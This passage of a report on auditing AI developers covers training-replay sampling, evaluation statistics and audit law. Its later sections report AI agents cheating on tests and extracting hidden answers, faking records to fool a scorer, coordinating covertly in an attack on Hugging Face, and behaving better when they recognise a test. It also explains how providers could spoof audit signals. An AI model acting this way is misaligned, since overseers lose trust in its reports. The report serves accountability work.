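| 5 skipped adjustments | 0 | 37 | 46 | 265 seconds | 365 seconds | +38% |

Guided sampling saves time only for an auditor who already knows how the provider cheats, because the researchers used the planted errors to set the sample sizes. The guided sample of 12 steps would include one of the five skipped adjustments only 11% of the time. An auditor who wants a 90% chance of catching either type of cheating, with five false steps, needs the guided sample of 46. A random sample of 37 gives the same chance and takes 100 seconds less.

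The provider also writes the records used to compute the scores. When Xia and colleagues replaced the signals at the false steps with ordinary-looking values, none of those steps reached the priority group, and guided sampling needed 92 steps, compared with 74 for random sampling. Random sampling is the safer default against a provider who knows the scoring rule, but guided sampling suits a client who mainly fears careless mistakes, since nobody is trying to hide those.

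### When sampling is cheaper than repeating the run

The program took 766 seconds to check all 100 steps of the smaller model. It treated each step as a separate job, so it replayed 395 steps, or about four for each one checked. Replaying the run once from start to finish would have taken about 195 seconds at the same speed, which is less time than the random sample of 37 steps took. For a run this short, replaying the whole run is better than checking a sample.

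In longer runs, the auditor replays a smaller share of the steps, but making the run exactly reproducible adds more time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, exact reproducibility slowed training by 13.4% with texts of 512 tokens, 25.9% with 1,024 and 49.9% with 2,048. Nearly all of the slowdown came from fixing the order of calculation. Hashing and saving checkpoints added less than one percentage point.

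The slowdown is the same whatever the size of the sample, and the provider faces it even in runs that nobody audits.

Let x be the slowdown, n the number of steps drawn, r the number replayed for each one drawn, and N the length of the run. The client's alternative is to repeat the run in the ordinary way on chips it trusts and use its own copy of the model. Sampling costs less than this if

x + (1 + x) × r × n / N < 1

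N > r × n × (1 + x) / (1 − x)

With 230 draws and 3.95 steps replayed for each, the results are as follows.

| Slowdown | Shortest run for which sampling is cheaper | Cost for 100,000 steps, as a share of an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 1,190 steps | 14% |
| 25.9% | 1,540 steps | 27% |
| 49.9% | 2,720 steps | 51% |
| 100% or more | None | Over 100% |

Sampling 230 steps of a 100,000-step run costs only about 1% as much as the run itself. The remaining cost is the slowdown from making training reproducible, so a client with a long run gains much more from faster reproducible training than from a better choice of steps. If the client needs exact reproducibility anyway, the slowdown isn't an extra cost of the audit, and sampling costs less than a complete replay for any run longer than about 910 steps.

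### Three other designs

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE for clients who are not allowed to see the model. The auditor samples blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The replay takes place in an enclave, a part of the provider's processor that the provider cannot read or alter, and the client learns only the result. The blocks are small because enclaves have too little memory for a whole large model.

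AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to 36% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. It does not need exact matches, but hashing the data that passes between blocks takes time. Checking one block took 21 to 122 seconds. The detection rates were calculated from the number of blocks each attack must touch. If a provider skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would detect this 87% of the time. If it alters a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half of the blocks would detect this only 50% of the time.

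In OVIG, a committee of auditors replays randomly chosen intervals of up to 2,000 steps. The system relies on most of the committee being honest and on deposits that a cheating provider loses. It can work with different types of chip because Su and colleagues first measured how much honest replays differ on ten of them. They report that none of the attacks they tried succeeded and that the system added 14.3% to the computing for a small language model, excluding the initial measurements. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000.

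The tolerance brings back the problem of false alarms. When Su and colleagues set it using one dataset and applied it to another, it rejected 1.1% of honest intervals in the worst case. If such errors were independent, checking ten intervals per provider would wrongly flag about one honest provider in ten. In their other tests, where they also set the tolerance on one set-up and applied it to another, it rejected at most 0.1% of honest intervals.

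OPEN-1B is a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can check. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn published the training data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A single step gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. When faults interrupted the training, the team restarted it from earlier checkpoints and used the hashes to check the steps they had to repeat.

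They hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. This could in principle find even a single false step, but somebody would have to assign the steps. If volunteers chose steps at random instead, covering every step would take about 960,000 checks on average, or 12 times the number of steps in the run.

| System | Built by | What the auditor samples | Whom the parties have to trust | Reported extra cost |
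|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | Xia and colleagues | Single steps | The auditor, who sees the data and model | 13% to 50% more training time |
| AFTUNE | Jin and colleagues | A few layers for a few steps | The maker of the enclave | 11% to 36% more training time |
| OVIG | Su and colleagues | Intervals of up to 2,000 steps | Most of a committee | 14.3% more computing, including audits |
| OPEN-1B | Donaghy and colleagues | Single steps | Enough volunteers to cover the run | About five times the training time |

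The percentages come from different models and methods, so they do not show which system is cheapest. But OPEN-1B is clearly far more expensive than the others. Training it cost about $96,000 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed for chip inspections. The ordinary software that Donaghy and colleagues used for comparison could have processed the same text for about $14,000.

An auditor who sampled 230 steps and started each replay from the nearest published checkpoint would replay about 50 steps per sample, at a total cost of roughly $9,000. A single client would do better to train its own copy. The extra $82,000 makes more sense for a model with many users, since the developer pays it once and every user can rely on the checks.

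### What a successful replay leaves open

A replay confirms that the steps it covers follow from the sealed records, but it does not show how much computing the developer used in total. Donaghy and colleagues describe an earlier training run in which the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens, so they changed the design. Replaying all 400 billion tokens of the released run would show nothing about the computing used for the earlier one. Replay also cannot find unrecorded runs, which chip inspections are meant to detect.

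A match also does not mean that the data are harmless. If the agreed dataset contains poisoned examples, an honest provider will train on them and pass the audit. Xia and colleagues simulated this case, and the detection rate was zero, as they expected. Publishing the data, as the makers of OPEN-1B did, lets other people look for such examples, though few can search hundreds of billions of tokens thoroughly.

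The client also needs to know that the model it uses is the one the audited run produced. It can check this by comparing hashes if it receives the parameters. If the provider keeps them and only answers questions over the internet, somebody has to check the answers as well. AFTUNE can also replay parts of the calculations that produce those answers.

### How far the tests are from frontier training

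Training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter for each token. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 26,000 times higher. The 100-step test of ReplayAudit used less than 10^17 FLOP, which is less than a billionth of the threshold.

Larger runs need larger checkpoints, though not necessarily more draws. A ReplayAudit checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model is about 60 megabytes, because it holds only the extra parameters. If a model with 1 trillion parameters stored its training state in the same format as OPEN-1B, each checkpoint would be about 10 terabytes. An auditor would need at least 125 H100s to hold one in memory, and saving one every five steps for 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes of storage. Saving fewer checkpoints would mean replaying more steps for each draw.

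The 90-day run in the section on chip inspections cost about $650 million. If it had 100,000 steps and slowed down as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did, making it exactly reproducible would cost between $87 million and $324 million. Replaying 230 randomly drawn steps would add $7 million to $9 million. With a 90% chance of detection, the audit would break even when the chance of a false record times the loss averted (π × L) reached a value between about $104 million and $370 million, depending on the slowdown.

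A provider who skips 1% of the steps in this run saves about $6.5 million, which is far too little to justify the audit. A backdoor could do much more harm, but if it involved only ten steps, the auditor would have less than a 10% chance of replaying any of them. The audit is most likely to be worthwhile against cheating that is both harmful and widespread, such as replacing a large part of the agreed data. If a tenth of the steps were false, replaying just 22 randomly chosen steps would give a 90% chance of detection. The provider would still have to train reproducibly from the first step.

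## Re-checking a sample of reported safety test results

Replaying training steps can confirm how a provider trained a model, but not how the finished model behaves. Developers test behaviour separately and publish the results when they release a model. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous requests, or 99.9%. The developer is the claimant, and the unit is a test run, made up of one request, the model's answer and its grade. A run is bad if the record shows a refusal but the model gave dangerous help.

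### Where the figure can go wrong

| Part of the claim | Example of an error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Many of the requests are harmless | Experts read a random sample of requests |
| Runs | The developer tested an earlier version of the model | The auditor re-runs a random sample |
| Grading | The grading program mistakes a polite warning for a refusal | People grade a random sample of answers again |
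| Arithmetic | The total counts crashed runs as refusals | A computer recalculates the total from every grade |
| Effort | Nobody tried rewording the requests that the model refused | Somebody else designs new tests |
| Reporting | The developer ran ten sets of tests and published the best | The auditor gets a complete list of the tests |

Sampling works for the tests, the runs and the grading, because the auditor can draw requests and answers at random from the developer's files. The auditor doesn't need to sample the arithmetic, since a computer can easily add up all 10,000 grades. An auditor who samples the published runs cannot detect too little effort on the tests or tests that went unreported, just as one who samples registered chips cannot find unregistered ones.

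A developer can hide failures by reporting only its best results. Suppose a model complies with 0.3% of dangerous requests, and the developer runs ten sets of 1,000 requests. There is an 89% chance that the model complies with at most one request in at least one set. The developer can then report a refusal rate of at least 99.9%, and an auditor who re-checks every run in that set will find nothing wrong. Sealing a list of planned tests before running them would prevent this, as sealing the training record does in Xia and colleagues' protocol.

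The number of attempts matters because an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, therefore distinguishes confirming a developer's results from testing the model by other methods.

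According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually confirm results by re-running only those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This directs effort to results where an error could change a decision. But a developer could exploit this habit, as with guided sampling of training steps, so the auditor should also re-run a few results chosen at random. One different answer doesn't prove misreporting, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

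### How many trials a low failure rate needs

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, setting (1 − p)^n to 5% in the detection formula gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The bound rises if the model fails any of the trials.

| Failures | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
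|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7,800 |

A developer who saw one failure in 1,000 trials can report a 99.9% refusal rate, although the true failure rate could be as high as 0.47%.

Showing that a model is bad takes fewer trials than confirming that it is good. If the true failure rate is 1%, 300 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. But a single failure does not refute a claimed failure rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate will also fail at least once in 300 trials about 26% of the time. A fairer test is to run 630 trials and reject the claim if three or more failures occur. This test catches a model with a true rate of 1% about 95% of the time and wrongly rejects one with a rate of 0.1% less than 3% of the time.

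Even models that meet the claimed failure rate will often fail at least once in 3,000 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing them all without a failure. When a model does fail, the auditor can conclude that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, but not that the claim is false.

The same numbers apply to grading. If experts re-read 300 answers marked as refusals and agree with every grade, up to 1% of the refusals could still be wrongly graded, so a reported failure rate of 0.1% could really be about 1.1%. To support a claim of 0.1%, they would have to re-read about 3,000 answers, and even then the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%.

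### Why related requests count for less

Test writers often produce a large set by rewording a small number of requests. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds little information. With g versions of each request, n trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (g − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how closely the results for different versions of a request agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The table shows 3,000 clean trials, with 30 versions of each of 100 requests.

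| ρ | Equivalent number of independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 770 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

If the results contain no failures, the auditor can't estimate ρ, because there is no pattern of failures to examine. Writing 3,000 different requests avoids most of the problem, but they still represent only the dangers the writers thought of.

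### What the trials and the reading cost

Epoch AI allows a model up to $300 and 72 hours for each unsolved mathematical problem in its tests. At $300 each, 300 trials would cost $90,000 and 3,000 would cost $900,000. A short request and answer costs far less. At one cent each, 3,000 trials would cost $30.

The cost of having experts read answers is harder to estimate. OpenAI had five or more engineers review each task in its audits of coding tests, but it did not publish their hours or pay. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and takes ten minutes to judge a short answer. Reading 3,000 answers would then cost $50,000, far more than the trials.

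The stopping rule gives a minimum value for π × L, where π is the chance that the claim is false and L is the loss averted. The last check is worth its cost only if π × L is at least that large.

| Check | Failure rate if the claim is false | Number of checks | Total cost | Smallest π × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run at $300 | 1% | 300 | $90,000 | $600,000 |
| Long run at $300 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $900,000 | $6 million |
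| Expert reading at $17 | 1% | 300 | $5,000 | $33,000 |
| Expert reading at $17 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $50,000 | $330,000 |

For safety claims, the chance that a claim is false (π) and the harm a false claim could cause (L) are both guesses. The fixed cost, mainly for secure access to the model and a working copy of the test software, is also unknown. But if a dangerous release could do $1 billion of harm, even the most expensive check in the table is worth its cost when the chance of a false claim is 0.6%.

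An auditor may run out of time before running out of money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model. A voluntary standard for such work states that at least 20 are often necessary. The four business days spanned six calendar days, enough for two 72-hour runs back to back, so SecureBio would have had to run 1,500 at once to finish 3,000 such runs.

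### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI and Epoch AI have published audits that show how many errors a careful check can find. The audited tests measure capability, not safety, but developers use capability scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts reviewed each one.

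OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI picked the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description left out, and the other seven had other faults.

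OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were likely to be flawed, so applying the 59.4% rate to the whole set, which would give 297 flawed problems, isn't justified. The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. The 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit are probably better, since o3 repeatedly found answers that passed their tests. But some of those tests may be too lenient, and models may have seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its recorded reasoning referred to the software's release notes.

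Checking a random sample of 60 of the 362 problems would narrow the range. If all 60 were sound, the 95% upper bound on the share of flawed problems among the 362 would be about 5%, and the share in the whole set would be between 16.4% and 20%.

Choosing problems by risk helped OpenAI find more flawed ones. If the other 362 problems are all sound, a random sample of 138 would have contained about 23 flawed problems instead of 82. At six reviews per problem, OpenAI needed about ten reviews to find each flawed problem, while a random sample would have needed about 37. If a review takes an hour and costs $100, that is about $1,000 per flawed problem compared with $3,700.

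The best model at the time scored 80.9%. If no model could legitimately solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so most of the best model's failures could have been caused by flawed tests.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

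The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit does not show how many of the 445 tasks the filter passed are broken. Reviewing a small random sample of those would again have been useful.

Errors in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault the engineers cited most often was that the tests accept incomplete fixes.

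Re-running a flawed test reproduces its flaws. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. The match is good evidence that OpenAI ran the tests and added up the results correctly, but about 30% of the tasks were broken in both runs.

### Five per cent in one check, 42% in another

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematical problems. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI then corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, together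 42% of the set.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the low error count in the first sample. If 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of 20 would include at most one of them about once in 3,500 tries. Epoch AI may have counted smaller faults in 2026, and the set had changed since 2024. But leaving out the 50 hardest problems, which form an expansion set, barely changes the rate, because 43% of the other 300 also needed changes. If the error rate was the same in 2024 and both reviews counted the same faults, the earlier reviewers noticed only about one error in eight.

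A larger subsample in 2024 would not have revealed the errors that those reviewers could not see.

Epoch AI corrected or removed the flawed problems, as a buyer does in rectifying inspection, while OpenAI stopped using the coding tests it had audited. Under the all-or-none rule, an error rate of 42% justifies checking every problem if the harm from leaving one flawed problem in the set is more than 2.4 times the effort of checking one.

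### One set of runs, three results

Even when nobody disputes what happened in a run, the result can depend on how the tester counts it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated during testing (METR, 2026).

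| How METR counts a cheating run | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the range in that row is so wide.

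Changing the rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24, while the upper end of the range under the standard rule is eight times the lower end. An auditor could re-grade every run and agree with METR on all of them, but still not know which estimate to use. A developer could publish only the most convenient of the three estimates and still be reporting genuine runs. The auditor should therefore ask for the result under each rule, or for a rule the developer fixed before testing began.

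### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

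Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. If every transcript were a million tokens long, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, and would cost $6.5 million at $100 an hour. Three people reading ten hours a day would get through less than 0.3% of them in six days.

METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts. The model searched them 12 times, each time for a different type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. The three investigators also read many messages themselves, along with passages that the model had mostly selected. They used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigation covered only what the agents did and why. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that an investigation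 that also traced the causes back to training could take weeks or months.

### Random, guided and AI-assisted reading

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how complete this selection was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to the selected transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that roughly 30% could be traced to the selected transcripts.

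OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some of the original ones. METR drew another 100 messages and linked 99 to agents in the larger set, so the 95% upper bound on the missing share is 4.7%. These small random samples let METR estimate how much was missing from the records, which it could not have done by reading more of the selected transcripts.

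Reading a random sample of transcripts is likely to miss rare behaviour. Only three to six transcripts showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, so a random sample of 30 would have had between a 7% and 13% chance of including at least one. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another or altered the output. A sample of 30 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of those.

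An AI model can search everything for rare cases, but it makes mistakes in both directions.

| Check | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for faked records | Several known cases | Not measured |
| Search for agents that considered alerting a human | Not measured | 4 to 7 of 10 hits |
| AI agents and a researcher reviewing SWE-bench Pro tasks | At least 49 of the 249 that engineers found | Not measured |

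An earlier search for deception had missed the faked records. METR also found that one AI analyst left out a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found no case of the model misleading the investigators but could not rule it out. Having the same model reread everything is a weak remedy because it may well miss the same things again.

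The methods work better together. An AI model can search all the records, and people can then check a random sample of what it did not flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts, and people read 60 of the other 1,200 and find nothing. Up to about 60 of the 1,200 could still contain something the model missed. Reading the sample in full would take 3,000 hours and cost $300,000, so in practice people would have to check short passages, and could miss behaviour that only makes sense in context.

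Faked records limit all three methods. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the fakes that METR found were obvious, small-scale tests of the technique, but a reader couldn't detect a good enough fake. As with ballots, the auditor needs records that nobody under investigation could have altered.

### Models that recognise a test

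A model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

Let t be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it refuses every dangerous request in those. If it fails a share p of the time when it does not suspect a test, the measured failure rate is

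(1 − t) × p

If a model recognises 95% of trials as tests and behaves safely in those, but behaves unsafely in 2% of the rest, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 0.1%. Running 3 million trials instead of 3,000 would only measure that misleading rate more precisely. If all 3,000 trials were clean, only about 150 of them would be evidence about behaviour outside tests, and the upper bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour there would be 2%. An auditor who knew that the model recognised 95% of trials could compensate by running 60,000, but if the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The auditor will rarely know the recognition rate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its recorded reasoning.

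Evaluators disagree about how much they can still learn from test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings, but he also sees strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue goals beyond their task. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. Finding no misbehaviour in a sample would then not show whether a model was safer or just better at avoiding detection.

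One response is to sample ordinary use, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI found incidents by monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. But dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, an auditor who wants 3,000 of them has to search 30 million conversations. Software would have to do the searching, and people would have to check a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

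## Yearly audits of AI developers

An audit of a whole AI developer covers its test results and its other claims about safety. For example, it may claim that its board approved a release, that a filter was on during an incident, or that nobody copied the finished model without permission.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a developer's models and software, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions. Findings about one model may not hold for the whole company. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who tests only the best-known product has an unrepresentative sample.

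Developers also change a model's settings. Loosening a filter or connecting a new tool can make the same model more dangerous, so a finding about settings may become misleading within days or weeks. If such findings stay accurate for four weeks, a yearly check covers about 8% of the year.

### Claims with nothing to sample

A board's approval of a release is a single fact (N = 1), so the auditor can't draw a larger sample but can look for more kinds of evidence. Suppose the minutes, a dated email and an interview with a director each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a false claim of approval. By the detection formula, the three together have an 87.5% chance of exposing it. But if the same manager wrote the minutes, sent the email and briefed the director, checking all three is only slightly more likely to expose a false claim than checking one.

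Auditors can sample access logs, incident records and test reports in the usual way. If a developer claims that a filter ran all year, auditors can sample from the year's 8,760 hours. If the filter was off for 1% of those hours, checking about 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one hour when it was off.

Smaller sets of records need the exact formula. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general referred to 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a developer had 80 incident records and its staff had mishandled eight of them, checking a random 20 would have a 91% chance of including at least one of the eight. The check would still miss any incident that nobody recorded.

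### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of developers into four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, tested from outside, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
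| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

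A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps in the paperwork. At level 2, the auditor also re-runs some of the developer's internal tests and checks whether staff followed the release rules, which can expose carelessness and selective reporting. A level 3 audit should reveal most concealment, including large undeclared training runs, and a level 4 audit should reveal even fairly small undeclared runs.

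Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and recommend that the most advanced reach level 2 soon. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

### What a higher level adds

The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, so the estimates come partly from people who might do the audits.

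Most of the cost of a level 1 audit is the testers' time, and each further test costs about as much as the last. At level 2, the fixed cost is higher because the auditors must agree on confidentiality terms, set up secure access and learn how the company works. After that, checking one more log entry or decision record is fairly cheap. Level 3 adds monitoring software that runs for years, which raises the fixed cost again but brings the cost of checking one more record close to zero.

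The main benefit of moving to a higher level is that the auditor can recognise kinds of falsehood they couldn't before. More tests at level 1 would never uncover a hidden system, because the auditor tests only what the company provides.

Brundage and colleagues give no detection rates. The rates and exact fees below are assumptions, based on their description of each level.

| Level | Fee | Chance of catching a careless false claim | Chance of catching a deliberate one |
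|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450,000 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | $1 million | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | $5 million | 80% | 60% |

Auditing has diminishing returns when false claims come from carelessness. If fees are the only cost counted, level 1 is worth buying once π × L, the chance of a false claim times the loss averted, exceeds $1.5 million. Level 2 becomes the best choice at about $2.8 million and level 3 at about $13 million.

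For a buyer who mainly fears deliberate deception, no audit is worth its fee until π × L reaches about $8 million. Above that, level 3 is the best choice, because levels 1 and 2 find almost no deception. However, auditors cannot yet reliably provide level 3 audits.

### What the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). From 2028, the rule will apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

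The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the signed law, requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

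The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, but may require the auditor to review them at its offices and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer writes the framework itself, so an auditor can truthfully report that it has complied with a weak one. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told a panel on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, according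 to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A published list of required records and tests would partly meet both industry objections.

The fines are small. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a yearly audit catches half of all violations, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000 to the developer, which is 0.1% of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue. Lost customers and lawsuits may deter developers more.

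Latham & Watkins reported that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act required such an audit when Illinois acted. These two laws and parts of the EU's AI Act mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the EU act doesn't require yearly outside audits of developers.

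Congress could still change what states may require of audits. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits. On 19 November, its co-author Lori Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the new version would also require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Two of the three speakers on the December panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

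### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it says commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls.

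On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the team can interview |
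| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main question in an Illinois audit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

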